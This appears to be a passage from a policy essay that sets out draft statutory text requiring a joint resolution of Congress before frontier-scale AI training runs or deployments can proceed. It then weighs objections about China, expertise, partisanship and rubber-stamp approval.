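1. "Notwithstanding any other law, no person, officer or agency may begin or continue a covered training run, or deploy a covered model, unless a joint resolution enacted after this Act approves that run or deployment."
2. "A covered training run is computation that brings the total used to make a model above 10²⁸ operations. The total includes computation used to make any earlier model whose weights the new model reuses, or whose output the developer produced in order to train it. A covered model is a model that results from a covered training run."
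3. "To deploy a model is to use it for any purpose other than testing it, whether inside or outside the organisation that made it, or to give anyone else access to its weights."
4. "An approving resolution shall read: 'Congress approves the activity described in submission number __, within the limits stated there, until __.' It covers nothing that the submission does not disclose."
5. "No officer or agency may spend funds from this or any other Act on an activity that this section forbids. No funds are available to a federal project that trains or deploys covered models in any month until its head certifies under penalty of perjury that the project has complied with this section."
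6. "During an armed attack or a cyberattack of comparable severity on the United States, the President may use an existing covered model to defend against that attack for up to 21 days. He may not use this power to begin or continue a training run or to release a model's weights, and may not use it again within one year."
7. "If a court holds the procedure for approving resolutions invalid, the prohibition remains in force until a later law lifts it. If a court holds the prohibition invalid as applied to a federal project, no funds from any Act are available for that project's covered training runs or deployments until a later law provides them."

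The words "officer or agency" close the gap in S. 2938, and "continue" covers a run that passes the threshold after it starts. "Notwithstanding any other law" stops officials from relying on an older statute such as the Defense Production Act. The funding fallback might still fail if a court thought the president had exclusive power to act, but that is unlikely for a training run.

The statute would also need the fast-track deadlines, inspection powers, penalties and a list of people who could sue. If Congress wanted to review the whole project periodically, it could add an expiry date to every approval and to the project's legal authority, but it should not add one to the ban.

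### Objections

House Speaker Mike Johnson argues that the United States "cannot have a moratorium on the development of AI" because it would lose its edge to China. Congress could answer that an approval requirement is not a moratorium if Congress votes within twenty days. A twenty-day delay would use up about a ninth of a six-month lead, and less if the project applied while it was still building the data centre. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises and endorses Amodei's more general reply to worries about China, which is that the United States has other ways to slow China down and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

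These replies deal with delay better than with refusal. If Congress turned down a run that a rival then carried out, the country could lose much more than twenty days. How serious this is depends on whether the run would have been safe and whether the rival would have slowed down too. Members can consider both questions when they vote. The objection is strongest when the lead is very small, because even an ordinary review could use up most of it. A president would then have good reason to ask Congress for a standing approval with broad limits.

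Most members of Congress do not understand AI well enough to judge a training run, as critics could also point out, but they would only have to decide whether the expected benefit justified the risks that testers had reported, not choose the training method. The greater danger is that all their information would come from officials who wanted the run. Congress could give the Government Accountability Office technical staff with access to the project. These staff could report their findings but would have no legal power to stop the run, which should avoid the problem in *Bowsher*.

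The objection about partisanship is harder to answer. From January 2027 Democrats will control both chambers while Trump is president, and some members might vote against any run he proposed, or for a run in exchange for something unrelated. A regulator with some independence would be less exposed to this. But party loyalty does not decide every vote, as Congress showed with the MX missile in 1985. A president who offered real safeguards would have some chance of winning over the eight representatives needed in the hypothetical case.

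The opposite worry is that a Congress controlled by the president's party would approve everything. Britain's experience with statutory instruments makes this plausible, and approval could make matters worse by giving a reckless training run the authority of a law. It would help somewhat to hold separate votes on training and deployment, so that members had test results before the later votes, and to bar any vote until the auditors had reported. These measures would make the president ask in public and leave a record of who had agreed. They would not make a loyal majority sceptical, but when the majority was small, a few doubtful members might be enough to block approval.

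Congress would also have to enact the statute. Trump has written, according to Roll Call, that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, so he would probably veto a stand-alone bill requiring congressional approval. Congress would have more leverage if he asked it for money or new powers to build a national AGI project. It could then put the approval requirement in the same law, as it did with the legislative veto under Hoover, and would not need two-thirds of both chambers to add it later.
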